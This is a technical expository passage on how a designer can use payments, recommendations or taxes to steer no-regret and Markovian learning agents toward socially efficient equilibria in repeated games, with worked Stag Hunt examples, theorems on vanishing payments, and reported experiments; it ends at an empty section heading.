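# Steering learning agents toward socially efficient outcomes in repeated games

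## Repeated games, learning agents and a designer with a social goal

In a repeated game, the same agents face the same decision over and over, and each agent's payoff depends on the others' choices as well as its own. Examples include commuters picking a route every morning, firms bidding in the same auction every day, and devices sharing a radio channel. Agents seldom calculate the best play in advance. They try different actions and repeat the ones that worked well. They can settle into behaviour that leaves all of them much worse off than an arrangement that was available from the start.

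A growing number of researchers in game theory, economics and machine learning study what an outside party can do about this. This party, called the designer (or mediator, principal or planner), may pay or tax the agents, suggest actions to them, or change the rules of the game. Steering means using these powers so that the agents' own learning leads them to an outcome that scores well on a social objective, most often social welfare, the sum of the agents' payoffs.

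### The stage game and its equilibria

The agents play the same game, called the stage game, in every round. It consists of a list of agents, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to every agent for every combination of actions. The Stag Hunt is a small example that shows most of what goes wrong. Two hunters each choose whether to hunt a stag or a hare, without seeing the other's choice. Catching the stag takes both hunters, but either can catch a hare alone. The first number in each cell is the row hunter's payoff.

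| | Stag | Hare |
|---|---|---|
| **Stag** | 1, 1 | 0, 0.75 |
| **Hare** | 0.75, 0 | 0.75, 0.75 |

The same structure appears wherever an effort is worthwhile only if others join in. In *Learning to Steer Markovian Agents under Model Uncertainty*, Huang, Thoma and colleagues (2024) give the example of a social planner who subsidises joint ventures or the adoption of a new technology.

A hunter can also use a mixed strategy, which is a probability distribution over an agent's actions, such as playing Stag with probability 0.6 and Hare with probability 0.4. If the other hunter plays Stag with probability p, playing Stag earns p on average and playing Hare always earns 0.75, so Stag is the better choice only when p is above 0.75.

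That comparison yields all the Nash equilibria, the sets of strategies from which no agent gains by changing its own alone. If both play Stag, a hunter who switches lowers its payoff from 1 to 0.75. If both play Hare, a hunter who switches lowers its payoff from 0.75 to 0. Both equilibria are strict, meaning that any such switch lowers the agent's payoff. The third equilibrium is mixed: each hunter plays Stag with probability 0.75, which leaves the other indifferent between Stag and Hare. Welfare is 2 when both hunt stag and 1.5 when both hunt hare. It also averages 1.5 at the mixed equilibrium, because the hunters choose differently in three rounds out of eight on average, and the losses in those rounds cancel the gains over hunting hare from the rounds when both hunt stag.

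Two ratios measure how much welfare can be lost when a game has several equilibria. The price of anarchy is the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare of the worst equilibrium, which in the Stag Hunt is 2/1.5, or 4/3. The price of stability divides by the welfare of the best equilibrium instead, and in the Stag Hunt it equals 1. Garrido-Merchán (2026), in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?*, a monograph that translates game theory into the language of reinforcement learning, points out that a device for selecting among equilibria could recover the difference between the two ratios, which in the Stag Hunt is the whole loss. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, suppose two agents earn 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector earns 5 and the other agent 0. Each agent earns more by defecting whatever the other does, so mutual defection, with welfare 2, is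 the only equilibrium, and both ratios equal 3. Because there is no better equilibrium to select, the designer has to change what the agents stand to gain.

So far each agent has randomised independently. A designer can also correlate their choices by drawing a joint action from some distribution and privately telling each agent its own part, called a recommendation. The distribution is a correlated equilibrium, a concept introduced by Robert Aumann, if every agent prefers to follow its recommendation after seeing it. In the Stag Hunt, a designer could toss a fair coin and recommend Stag to both or Hare to both. Each hunter can infer what the other was told, so following the recommendation is best, and welfare averages 1.75. That is worse than always recommending Stag, but in some other games correlation gives higher welfare than every Nash equilibrium. Garrido-Merchán works through the game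 of chicken, in which two drivers get 6 each if both swerve and 0 each if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 2 and the other gets 7. The best Nash equilibrium has a welfare of 9.33. A designer who recommends swerving to both half the time, and splits the other half evenly between the two outcomes in which only one swerves, achieves an average welfare of 10.5.

Learning theory needs a weaker notion as well. In a coarse correlated equilibrium an agent must decide whether to follow before it sees its recommendation, and the only alternative is to commit to one fixed action. Formally, a distribution σ over joint actions $a$ qualifies if, for every agent $i$ and every fixed action $a'_i$,

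$$\mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(a'_i, a_{-i})\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{a\sim\sigma}\big[u_i(a)\big],$$

where $u_i$ is agent $i$'s payoff and $a_{-i}$ stands for the actions of everyone else. With two agents and two actions each, this set coincides with the correlated equilibria. With three actions it can be larger. Let two agents play rock-paper-scissors and always tie, a third of the time on each symbol. No fixed action would earn either of them more than the zero they already get, so the pattern is a coarse correlated equilibrium. Yet an agent that has just heard "rock" knows that the other is about to play rock too, and would rather play paper.

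### Regret, and one step of learning

Nothing yet explains how agents would arrive at any of these outcomes. The standard model of learning asks little of them. After T rounds, an agent's regret is how much more it would have earned with the best fixed action in hindsight:

$$R_i(T) \;=\; \max_{a'_i}\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} \Big[\, u_i(a'_i, a^t_{-i}) - u_i(a^t) \,\Big].$$

A no-regret learner is an agent whose average regret per round, $R_i(T)/T$, goes to zero whatever the others do. Many simple procedures have this property, and the best known is multiplicative weights. Each round, the agent multiplies the probability of each action by the exponential of a step size $\eta$ times the payoff that action would have earned, then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. *Learning a Game by Paying the Agents* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) shows that with m actions, payoffs between 0 and 1, and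 $\eta = \sqrt{\log m / T}$, regret over T rounds is at most $\sqrt{T \log m}$. For a hunter with two actions and 10,000 rounds, this bound is about 0.008 per round.

In this example, both hunters start with probability 0.70 on Stag. The step size is 0.5, which is far larger than the guarantee requires but makes the calculation easier to follow by hand. Stag earns 0.70 on average and Hare earns 0.75. The weight on Stag becomes 0.70 × exp(0.35) ≈ 0.993, and the weight on Hare becomes 0.30 × exp(0.375) ≈ 0.436. The new probability of Stag is therefore 0.993 / (0.993 + 0.436) ≈ 0.695.

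The step is tiny, but it leaves each hunter with a partner who is slightly less likely to hunt the stag, which widens Hare's advantage in the next round. The probability of Stag is about 0.61 after ten updates, 0.30 after twenty and 0.02 after thirty. Had the hunters started at 0.80, the same update rule would have led them to hunt the stag together. A smaller step size slows the movement but doesn't reverse it.

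Whichever no-regret procedures the agents use, their average play approaches the set of coarse correlated equilibria. This follows almost directly from the definitions. Average play is the probability distribution that gives each joint action the fraction of rounds in which it was played. An agent's average regret is exactly what it would gain under that distribution by switching from its recommended actions to the best fixed action. If this gain goes to zero for every agent, the inequality that defines a coarse correlated equilibrium holds in the limit.

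For the hunters, this guarantees a minimum payoff. Hare earns 0.75 in every round, so a hunter with vanishing regret must average at least that much in the long run, and total welfare cannot stay below 1.5. But two hunters who always play Hare also have zero regret, because Stag earns nothing when the partner plays Hare. Welfare is then half a unit below its maximum in every round.

For some games the floor is useful in itself. Tim Roughgarden's smoothness theorem, which Garrido-Merchán singles out as the result of most immediate practical value in the monograph, concerns games in which agents bear costs. If for any two joint actions $a$ and $a^*$ the inequality

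$$\sum_i \text{cost}_i(a^*_i, a_{-i}) \;\le\; \lambda\,\text{cost}(a^*) + \mu\,\text{cost}(a)$$

holds, with λ > 0 and μ < 1, then the price of anarchy is at most λ/(1 − μ), and the same bound covers the average cost under no-regret learning. Selfish routing on roads whose delays grow linearly with traffic satisfies such a condition, with a bound of 4/3. So a designer who can live with a third more congestion than necessary may leave those drivers alone. Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2026), in *Steering No-Regret Learners to a Desired Equilibrium*, consider the class of games that the theorem covers somewhat restrictive. And even where it applies, it limits the damage without moving anyone to the best outcome.

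### Which equilibrium learners reach

In *Average Case Performance of Replicator Dynamics in Potential Games*, Panageas and Piliouras (2014) calculated exactly how likely learners in a Stag Hunt are to reach the worse equilibrium, where both hunt hare. They used replicator dynamics, a continuous-time model in which the probability of an action grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the agent's current average. Multiplicative weights approaches this model as the step size shrinks to zero. Each hunter earned 5 if both hunted stag and 2 if both hunted hare. If only one hunted stag, that hunter earned 0 and the other earned 4. Choosing the two starting probabilities uniformly at random, they found that 73.6% of starting points lead to all-Hare and 26.4% to all-Stag. The remaining starting points form a single curve with zero area and lead to the mixed equilibrium.

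The proof rests on a quantity that stays constant along every path of the dynamics, which pins down the curve separating the two regions. The method carries over to the payoffs in the table above. There the boundary consists of the points, apart from the diagonal, at which the two hunters' probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$ satisfy

$$p_1^3(1-p_1) = p_2^3(1-p_2),$$

together with the mixed equilibrium itself. The area on the Hare side is (4 + 3π)/16, or about 84%. From a random start, then, expected welfare is roughly 1.58 out of a possible 2.

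Hare attracts so many starting points because it is the safer choice. Against a partner who tosses a coin, Stag earns 0.5 on average and Hare 0.75. This makes all-Hare the risk-dominant equilibrium, while all-Stag, which is better for everybody, is the payoff-dominant one. Occasional mistakes by the agents can make all-Hare even more likely. Garrido-Merchán analyzes a similar Stag Hunt in which one hunter at a time revises its action, usually but not always toward the one with the higher payoff. With a lot of noise, the pair spends 43% of its time at all-Hare and 26% at all-Stag. As the noise falls, the share of all-Hare rises to 99.995%. *Aspiration-based Perturbed Learning Automata in Games with Noisy Utility Measurements. Part A* (2025) recalls that another family of simple learners can also end up at the risk-dominant equilibrium.

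This tendency is strong but not universal, and it depends on the learning rule. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) compares two versions of the replicator model on a Stag Hunt in which a joint stag pays 5 and a hare always pays 3. In the usual linear version, a hunter must be 60% confident that its partner will hunt stag before it does the same, and most starting points lead to Hare. In a log-linear version, 43% is enough, and most starting points lead to Stag. A designer who knows the payoffs but is wrong about how the agents learn can therefore be wrong about whether the agents need help.

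The underlying problem is that an agent's learning responds only to differences between the payoffs of its own actions, while welfare depends on everyone's payoffs. Zhang, Chen and colleagues use this fact about learning to show that no observer can recover payoffs completely from behaviour, because adding a bonus to one agent's payoff that depends only on what the others do leaves its incentives unchanged. The bonus does change welfare. The signal an agent learns from therefore omits the externality, which is the effect of its action on the others. For example, a hunter who switches from Hare to Stag while the partner is already hunting the stag gains 0.25 and gives the partner 1, but learns only from its own gain.

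### Why repetition alone is not enough

Repetition can itself support efficient outcomes, because agents who will meet again can reward and punish each other. The folk theorem describes which payoffs this can sustain when agents discount the future, so that a payoff one round away counts for γ times as much as a payoff now, with γ below 1. It covers any combination of average payoffs that the stage game can produce and that gives each agent strictly more than the others could hold it down to. If the set of such combinations is not degenerate and γ is close enough to 1, some equilibrium of the repeated game delivers the chosen combination. The threats in that equilibrium are credible because carrying them out is itself equilibrium play. The exact version of the theorem lets the agents condition their actions on a public random signal.

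The simplest threat is grim trigger, a strategy that cooperates until the other agent defects and then defects forever. In the Prisoner's Dilemma above, an agent that keeps cooperating with a grim-trigger partner collects 3/(1 − γ) in total. If it defects, it collects 5 once and 1 in every later round, for a total of 5 + γ/(1 − γ). Cooperation is at least as good when γ is 1/2 or more. Two agents this patient can sustain a welfare of 6 per round in a game whose only one-shot equilibrium yields 2.

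But the theorem also allows bad outcomes. With the same patience, the agents can reach an equilibrium in which both average 1.01, barely more than they would get from constant defection, or another in which one gets 4.3 and the other 1.01. In the repeated Stag Hunt, welfare can lie anywhere between 1.5 and 2. Someone or something still has to select an equilibrium. As Garrido-Merchán remarks, we learn almost nothing from hearing that two agents have reached an equilibrium of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma.

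Simple learners do not plan threats, because the regret formula measures how a different action would have fared against the others' past moves, as though those moves would have been the same regardless. Liu, Ozdaglar and colleagues (2026), in *Regret Minimization with Adaptive Opponents in Repeated Games*, give the example of tit-for-tat, the strategy that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. Two tit-for-tat players cooperate forever. Against the other's recorded cooperation, defection would have earned each player 5 instead of 3, so each player's regret grows by 2 every round, even though actually defecting would have ended the cooperation. A no-regret learner cannot behave like this, and two of them end in mutual defection, which earns them 0.2 each in the paper's scaling, compared with 0.6 each for the two tit-for-tat players.

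Learners can be designed to account for their opponents' reactions. Liu and colleagues define a version of regret that lets the opponents respond to the changed history, and tit-for-tat does well by this measure. However, without limits on how much the strategies remember, the new regret can grow linearly whatever the learner does, and one of their algorithms also needs opponents who change slowly. Accounting for reactions also does not necessarily narrow the set of outcomes that play can reach. Arora, Dinitz and Marinov (2018), in *Policy Regret in Repeated Games*, studied an earlier measure of this kind and found that it permits all coarse correlated equilibria and other outcomes as well.

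Some learners do find threats by chance. *Soft Decentralized Expected SARSA* (2026) analyses agents in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma who adapt gradually and whose strategies can depend on past play. For a range of discount factors, they reach the grim-trigger equilibrium from between 1/16 and 3/4 of the starting points, depending on how fast they learn. A designer could hardly rely on this happening.

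### The design problem

The designer's task therefore has two levels. At the upper level the designer chooses incentives, which one may write as θ. At the lower level the agents learn under those incentives until they settle into some behaviour x(θ). The designer has no direct hold on x. It can only choose θ so as to make

$$W\big(x(\theta)\big) - C\big(\theta, x(\theta)\big)$$

as large as possible, where W is welfare and C is what the intervention costs. Economists know this as a leader-follower or Stackelberg problem.

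For example, suppose the hunters start at 0.70 again and the designer charges a tax τ on hunting hare, so that Hare earns 0.75 − τ. If τ is below 0.05, Hare is still the better choice and the hunters drift down to it as before. If τ is above 0.05, they climb to Stag. Final welfare, counted before tax, is 1.5 in the first case and 2 in the second, where the tax ends up raising nothing because nobody hunts hare any more. The upper level can be hard because final welfare is flat on either side of this jump, so small changes in the tax usually won't show the designer whether to raise or lower it. A designer who does not know where the hunters start needs a tax above 0.75 to be safe, because only then is Stag the better choice against every possible partner.

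When a follower has several equally good responses, textbook treatments often assume it chooses the one the leader likes best. If we make the same assumption about two hunters whose game has two strict equilibria, they play the equilibrium the designer prefers, and a designer who does nothing appears to achieve a welfare of 2. Learning agents need not reach that equilibrium, so a model of the lower level has to specify how they learn, or at least what every admissible way of learning has in common.

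Besides taxing actions, the designer can pay agents for taking them. A well-chosen promise of payment can cost little. For example, an offer to compensate anyone who hunts the stag alone costs nothing once nobody does. The designer can also make recommendations, which leave the payoffs unchanged but affect what the agents know about each other's next move. Another option is to change the rules so that one hunter moves first in plain view. The second hunter then does best to copy the first, and once the first has learned this, it does best to hunt the stag.

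The models in the literature differ most in what the designer knows. In Zhang, Farina and colleagues' model, the designer knows the agents' payoffs but nothing about how they learn, except that their regret vanishes. It can make recommendations and non-negative payments, and it aims for vanishing payments, meaning that the average per round goes to zero although the total may grow. In Zhang, Chen and colleagues' model, the designer does not know the payoffs either. In each round, it first fixes a payment for every action and sends each agent a private signal. The agents then choose their strategies without seeing the payments. Afterward, the designer observes those strategies and the agents receive their payments. What the designer observes can matter a great deal. In games with several moves, it may have only trajectory feedback, which shows the moves made but not what the agents would have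 done at points the game did not reach.

Huang and colleagues object to the no-regret assumption. They argue that keeping regret low typically requires careful processing of the whole history, whereas people rely heavily on recent experience. Their agents are Markovian, meaning that the next strategy depends only on the current strategy and the current rewards. The designer knows the game and has a finite list of candidate learning rules that includes the true one, but it has only a single run in which to both identify that rule and steer the agents. Zhang, Farina and colleagues judge a designer by average play over a long horizon, while Huang and colleagues score the agents' strategies at the end of a fixed number of rounds and subtract the payments made along the way.

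Neither the no-regret assumption nor the Markovian assumption implies the other. An agent that plays the best response to the previous round is Markovian, but a clever opponent can keep its regret high forever, and a no-regret learner may draw on its entire past. Multiplicative weights with a fixed step size tuned to a known horizon satisfies both assumptions, which helps explain why it appears so often as a test case. Which assumption is safer depends on the agents. A designer facing bidding software with a documented no-regret algorithm can use the no-regret assumption with some confidence. The Markovian assumption looks closer to the truth for commuters who remember last week's traffic better than last year's.

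## Steering agents to a chosen equilibrium with payments that shrink to zero

A designer's task is easiest when it knows the stage game and has already chosen a pure equilibrium as its target, such as both players hunting stag in a stag hunt. If the designer can pay the agents but cannot fine them, change the rules or forbid any action, its main resource is its credibility, which lets it influence them by promising money for outcomes it does not expect to occur.

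### Promises that never fall due

Monderer and Tennenholtz (2011), in *K-Implementation*, asked how little money a designer of this kind needs. In their opening example, two agents each choose between a fast and a slow service provider. An agent alone on the fast provider gets 6, and an agent alone on the slow one gets 4. If both choose the same provider, each gets half as much, which is 3 on the fast provider or 2 on the slow one. Their total welfare is highest, at 10, when they choose different providers, but nothing in the game determines which agent takes the slow one.

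The designer promises agent 1 a payment of 10 if both choose the fast provider, and agent 2 a payment of 10 if both choose the slow one. Agent 1 now does better on the fast provider whatever agent 2 does. It gets 13 instead of 4 if agent 2 is also on the fast provider, and 6 instead of 2 if not. Agent 2 always does better on the slow provider, getting 4 instead of 3 if agent 1 is on the fast one, and 12 instead of 6 if not. So they split up, and the designer pays nothing because it promised payments only if both chose the same provider. Promises as small as 1 to agent 1 and 4 to agent 2 would also work.

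One action dominates another if it is never worse and sometimes better. A k-implementation is a set of non-negative promises under which agents who avoid dominated actions must end up at the target, and which then costs the designer at most k. For a target $z$ in a finite game, Monderer and Tennenholtz show that the lowest possible cost is

$$k(z) = \sum_i \max_{x_i}\big[u_i(x_i, z_{-i}) - u_i(z_i, z_{-i})\big],$$

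the sum of what each agent could gain by leaving the target alone. The reason is that the designer needs to reward an agent only for its target action. When everyone else complies, the reward must make up for the agent's best alternative, and the designer really pays this money. When someone else does not comply, the reward can be as large as necessary, because that situation does not arise once the promises have done their work. The cost is therefore zero exactly when the target is an equilibrium.

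A designer can secure all-Stag in the Stag Hunt for nothing, but mutual cooperation in the previous section's Prisoner's Dilemma costs 2 per agent per round. The total of 4 equals the whole welfare gain over mutual defection. Having no-regret learners as players does not lower this cost, because an agent that keeps cooperating builds up regret of 2 per round, as the tit-for-tat players did, unless the designer pays it at least that much to cooperate. Yorulmaz, Velicheti and colleagues (2025) prove a similar limit in *A Soft Inducement Framework for Incentive-Aided Steering of No-Regret Players*, for a game in which two agents decide whether to invest without knowing if conditions are good. If the designer wants an arbitrary pair of actions, payments that shrink to zero can fail even when combined with public signals about the conditions, and the designer may have to pay a constant amount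 every round.

For their zero-cost result, Monderer and Tennenholtz explicitly assume that the designer observes the agents' actions and that the agents believe the designer will pay. They assume very little about the agents' rationality. The cost formula applies only to a single target outcome. If the designer would accept any of several outcomes, finding the cheapest promises is NP-hard, so a fast general method is unlikely to exist.

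### The steering problem

This weak dominance is not enough to steer learning agents, because the target action may only tie with another action when everyone else complies. An agent that always plays the other action then has no regret, so nothing pushes it toward the target. The designer has to break the tie by actually paying the agents, and keep paying for as long as they might drift from the target.

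In *Steering No-Regret Learners to Optimal Equilibria*, Zhang, Farina and colleagues (2023; revised version presented at ACM EC 2024) formalized this as the "steering problem". The designer knows the payoffs, scaled to lie between 0 and 1, and a bound R(T) on each agent's regret that grows more slowly than T. In each round, the designer announces a payment to each agent for every possible outcome, up to a cap P. The agents then choose their strategies, and their regret takes the payments into account, including those they would have received for actions they did not choose. The designer succeeds if the payments and the directness gap, which is the distance between the average outcome and the target outcome, both go to zero.

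For games with a single simultaneous move, the payment rule is short. Let $d$ be the target and let $\alpha$ be a small bonus. Agent $i$ receives

$$p_i(a) = \begin{cases} \alpha + 1 & \text{if } a_i = d_i \text{ and someone else deviates,}\\ \alpha & \text{if } a_i = d_i \text{ and everyone else complies,}\\ 0 & \text{if } a_i \neq d_i. \end{cases}$$

In the Stag Hunt, a hunter who joins a successful stag hunt now gets 1 + α. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing from the hunt but receives 1 + α from the designer. Hare still earns 0.75. Stag is therefore better by 0.25 + α whatever the partner does, so it is strictly dominant, and the partner's unreliability no longer drives the hunters toward Hare.

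In the earlier example with multiplicative weights, the hunters started with a 70% probability of playing Stag and drifted to Hare. With α = 0.09, their probability of playing Hare instead falls to 0.3% after thirty updates. The expected compensation for hunting alone totals about 1.9 per hunter, however long the run lasts, while the bonus costs about 90,000 per hunter over a million rounds.

These hunters don't need the bonus, because All-Stag is a strict equilibrium and compensation alone makes Stag better by 0.25. With α = 0 they still converge, a little more slowly, at a total cost of about 2.5 each. The bonus is meant for targets where some agent is indifferent, and it lets a single rule work for every pure equilibrium.

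### Why the rule works for every no-regret learner

The theorem for single-move games sets

$$\varepsilon = \frac{4nR(T)}{T}, \qquad \alpha = \sqrt{\varepsilon},$$

where n is the number of agents and T is large enough that ε is at most 1. Both the average payment to each agent and the directness gap are then at most $2\sqrt{\varepsilon}$. The proof uses nothing about the agents except their regret.

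In a single round, an agent that leaves the target while everyone else complies loses the bonus α and gains nothing in the game itself, because the target is an equilibrium. If someone else also deviates, the agent loses 1 + α in payments and gains at most 1 in the game, because payoffs lie between 0 and 1. Complying is therefore better by at least α in both cases.

Now add up the rounds. Let $\delta_i^t$ be the probability that agent $i$ plays something other than its target action in round $t$. Had the agent always played the target action, it would have earned at least $\alpha \sum_t \delta_i^t$ more, so its regret is at least that large. Zhang and colleagues state R(T) for payoffs rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Payoffs and payments together can reach 2 + α, which is at most 3, so the actual regret is at most 3R(T), and the 4 in the theorem leaves some room. It follows that

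$$\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\delta_i^t \;\le\; \frac{4R(T)}{\alpha T} \;=\; \frac{\varepsilon}{n\alpha}.$$

Summing over the n agents gives an upper bound of ε/α = √ε on the share of rounds in which any agent is off target. The directness gap is the sum, over all outcomes, of the absolute difference between an outcome's probability under actual play and its probability under the target. Each deviation counts twice, once for the missing target outcome and once for the outcome that replaces it, so the gap is at most 2√ε.

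Each agent receives at most α per round, plus 1 in the rounds when someone else deviates. Its average payment is thus at most α + ε/α, which is smallest at α = √ε, where it is again 2√ε. A larger bonus would cost more in every round, while a smaller one would give the agents less reason to comply, so the designer would pay more compensation.

For two agents with R(T) = √T, ε is 8/√T. The bound is about 0.18 after a million rounds and 0.057 after a hundred million. It shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, so each tenfold improvement takes ten thousand times as many rounds, and getting it below 0.01 takes about a hundred billion rounds. The total the designer may have to pay grows like $T^{3/4}$. For a million rounds, the guarantee allows payments of up to about 179,000 per agent, in a game where no agent can earn more than a million.

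The same argument gives a better rate at a strict equilibrium. In the Stag Hunt with α = 0, every departure from Stag lowers the hunter's payoff by at least 0.25, so the share of rounds off target is at most ε/0.25. This bound is 0.032 after a million rounds and 0.0032 after a hundred million, and it also applies to the average payment to each hunter.

### Why a fixed total budget fails

Zhang and colleagues prove that there is a coordination game in which no fixed budget, however large, is enough to steer all learners whose regret grows like √T. The Stag Hunt illustrates the idea equally well.

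Suppose the designer can spend at most B over all rounds, and the hunters follow this rule. If all-Hare is an equilibrium under the payments announced for the round, both hunt hare. It stops being one only when the designer promises some hunter more than 0.75 for hunting stag alone. In that case, that hunter hunts stag, the other hunts hare, and the designer has to make the promised payment. This can happen at most 4B/3 times. Afterward, the designer has less than 0.75 left and can no longer credibly promise enough to change either hunter's choice, so both hunt hare in every remaining round.

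These hunters are no-regret learners. Rounds in which both hunt hare in equilibrium add no regret. In rounds when the designer pays, the lone stag hunter has made the best choice, so only the other hunter can have regret, at most 1 per round on the rescaled payoffs. Total regret is therefore at most the constant 4B/3, which √T eventually exceeds. With a budget of 1,000, 1.8 million rounds are enough. To stay within the regret bound in earlier rounds too, the hunters can play an equilibrium of each round until the bound is large enough.

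Few real learners behave like the hunters in the counterexample, who respond to generous offers by splitting up so that one of them can collect. The multiplicative-weights hunters above settle on Stag for total payments of about 2.5 each. The impossibility result therefore applies to designers who want a guarantee against every no-regret learner. It is an open question which narrower classes of learners a designer can steer with a finite total payment.

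### Games with several moves

Many interactions unfold over several moves, and agents often know only part of what has happened. Game theorists represent such an interaction as a tree in which each path from the root leads to one of |Z| endings. A strategy specifies what an agent would do at every point where it might move, including points that play never reaches. The designer's problem depends on whether it can see these unused parts of the strategies.

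With full feedback, it sees the strategies in their entirety. Writing $x_i$ for agent $i$'s strategy and $d_{-i}$ for the others' target strategies, Zhang and colleagues set the payment to

$$\alpha\, d_i^{\top}x_i \;+\; \big[u_i(x_i,d_{-i})-u_i(x_i,x_{-i})\big] \;-\; \min_{x_i'}\big[u_i(x_i',d_{-i})-u_i(x_i',x_{-i})\big].$$

The term with α is a bonus for playing the target strategy. The middle term is the difference between what the agent would have earned if everyone else had complied and what it actually earned. The last term keeps the payment from becoming negative, and the agent cannot influence it.

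Adding this payment to the agent's payoff $u_i(x_i,x_{-i})$ cancels everything that depends on both its own strategy and the others' actual behaviour. This leaves $u_i(x_i,d_{-i})$, the bonus, and a term the agent cannot control. Each agent therefore learns as if all the others were already playing the target, in which case it does best by complying. For the two hunters, the formula reduces to the simple rule, which pays 1 + α to a stag hunter whose partner hunts hare, α to one whose partner also hunts stag, and nothing to a hare hunter.

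The payments never exceed 3 per round, and both the average payment and the gap are at most $3|Z|\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, with the same ε and α as before. The bound again shrinks at the rate $T^{-1/4}$, but the factor |Z| can make the guarantee very weak. With two agents, regret √T and a tree of only 100 endings, the bound takes about 5 × 10¹⁵ rounds to fall to 0.1.

Seeing entire strategies is unusual, but it can happen. Monderer and Tennenholtz give the example of a system administrator who runs algorithms that users have submitted. The administrator may read the code, including any coin flips in it, but not change it.

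#### When the designer sees only the moves made

With trajectory feedback, the designer sees which ending play reached and can base payments only on that. The designer therefore can't use the formula above, because it compensates agents for what others would have done at points play did not reach. Trajectory feedback also creates another difficulty, which Zhang and colleagues demonstrate with a Stag Hunt for n agents.

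In each round of this game, chance picks one of n + 1 equally likely cases. In each of n cases, a different agent hunts alone, earning 1/2 for Hare and 0 for Stag. In the remaining case, the agents hunt as a group. Chance picks who moves first, the agents move in turn, and everyone earns 1 if they all choose Stag. If any agent chooses Hare, the hunt ends and everyone earns 0. When an agent moves, it cannot tell whether it is hunting alone or in a group.

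If everyone plays Stag, each agent averages 1/(n + 1) per round, twice what it gets when everyone plays Hare. Both are equilibria. Suppose everyone plays Hare and the designer wants one agent to try Stag. That agent would lose 1/2 whenever it hunts alone, which happens with probability 1/(n + 1). The designer could reward Stag in solo hunts, but those still occur once everyone plays Stag, so it would have to keep paying. It could instead reward an agent who opens a group hunt with Stag and sees the next agent choose Hare. This never happens when everyone plays Stag, so the designer would eventually pay nothing. But an agent opens a group hunt with probability only 1/(n(n + 1)), so the reward has to exceed n/2 to make up for the expected loss in solo hunts.

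For any fixed cap P, the designer therefore fails once the group is large enough. The proof uses about 4P agents, who play all-Hare whenever it is an equilibrium under the announced payments and some other equilibrium otherwise, so they have no regret. Yet in every round, the welfare shortfall and the total payment add up to at least 1/(4(n + 1)), so they cannot both shrink to zero.

The solution is to let the cap grow with the length of the interaction. If everyone has complied along the observed path, each agent receives α. If anyone has deviated, every agent that has complied receives P instead. With ε now standing for R(T)/T, Zhang and colleagues choose

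$$\alpha = 4|Z|^{1/2}\varepsilon^{1/4}, \qquad P = 2|Z|^{1/2}\varepsilon^{-1/4}.$$

When T is large enough that α is at most 1, average payments are at most $8|Z|^{1/2}\varepsilon^{1/4}$ and the directness gap is at most $2\varepsilon^{1/2}$. If regret grows like √T, average payments shrink like $T^{-1/8}$ and the gap shrinks like $T^{-1/4}$, but the promised payment P grows like $T^{1/8}$.

The proof cannot simply show that the target is dominant. In some trees, complying becomes dominant only if the designer pays at an ending that also occurs at the target, and such payments would never vanish. An agent's reason to comply may thus depend on the others complying first. The large P breaks this circle. An agent that deviates on a path where someone else has already deviated gives up P, and its regret bound does not let it do so often. So when one agent deviates, the others almost always comply,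 and the deviation earns about what it would earn against the target itself. Since the target is an equilibrium, that is no gain, and the agent also loses the bonus. Zhang and colleagues turn this into a bound on the total probability of deviating, Δ:

$$\Delta \;\le\; \frac{2P\varepsilon}{\alpha - 4|Z|/P}.$$

Average payments are then at most α + PΔ, and substituting the chosen values gives the rates above. Some agents may move away from the target before returning to it, as Zhang and colleagues observed in simulations of a Stag Hunt with multiplicative weights.

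Yorulmaz and Başar (2026), in *Learning and Steering in Incomplete-Information Games*, achieve the same two rates up to logarithmic factors for a designer that starts without knowing the agents' payoffs and sees only their moves, although they need a stronger assumption about how the agents learn. This suggests that the rates don't depend on the designer knowing the payoffs in advance.

### Experiments in four games

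Zhang and colleagues tested the trajectory-feedback scheme on four benchmark games. The agents used CFR+, a fast no-regret algorithm for game trees. The designer computed the best equilibrium beforehand with linear programming and paid nothing during the first ten iterations. The researchers considered the theorem's values for α and P very extreme, so they fixed P at 1, 2, 4 or 8 times the game's payoff range and adjusted α to the current gap.

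The targets were several kinds of correlated equilibrium. The designer recommended moves and steered agents toward the pure strategy of following the recommendations. The table covers extensive-form correlated equilibrium, in which an agent receives the recommendation for each move when it reaches that move. The payment columns give the highest tick mark on each plot's payment axis, in that game's own units, so they show only the rough size of the payments.

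| Game | Objective and its plotted range | Iterations plotted, smallest P | Payment scale, P = 1 × payoff range | Payment scale, P = 8 × payoff range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kuhn poker with three agents | Agent 1's payoff, −0.2 to 0.2 | about 30 | 8 | 60 |
| Sheriff: a smuggler may bribe an inspector | Welfare, 0 to 12.5 | about 40 | 50 | 300 |
| Ridesharing: two drivers compete for requests | Welfare, 4.5 to 6 | about 15 | 2 | 8 |
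| Battleship on small grids | Welfare, −0.75 to −0.55 | about 60 | 2 | 3 |

In all four games the agents reached the optimal value of the objective, and in most cases they reached the exact equilibrium after finitely many iterations. Welfare is constant in Kuhn poker because it is zero-sum, so the designer maximised one agent's payoff instead.

Zhang and colleagues report that a higher P speeds up convergence and raises payments. The plots show the effect on payments clearly, but the effect on speed is less clear. For the equilibria in the table, runs at the highest P are about as long as those at the lowest, except in ridesharing, where they take about 10 iterations instead of 15. In Kuhn poker, under one of the other equilibrium concepts, runs take about 2,000 iterations at the highest P, up from about 400 at the lowest.

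Convergence also depends heavily on the target. For a looser kind of correlated equilibrium in Kuhn poker, the runs lasted about 6,000 iterations. In ridesharing, the agents reached some of the loosest targets within three iterations, before the designer had paid anything, so these cases are not evidence that payments helped.

The experiments are much more encouraging than the theorems, since convergence took tens to thousands of iterations with a modest P. But the CFR+ agents update on exact payoffs for every action, and unlike the hunters in the budget argument, they do not coordinate to collect payments. The results provide little evidence about agents that learn from noisy experience.

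### Large promises and long horizons

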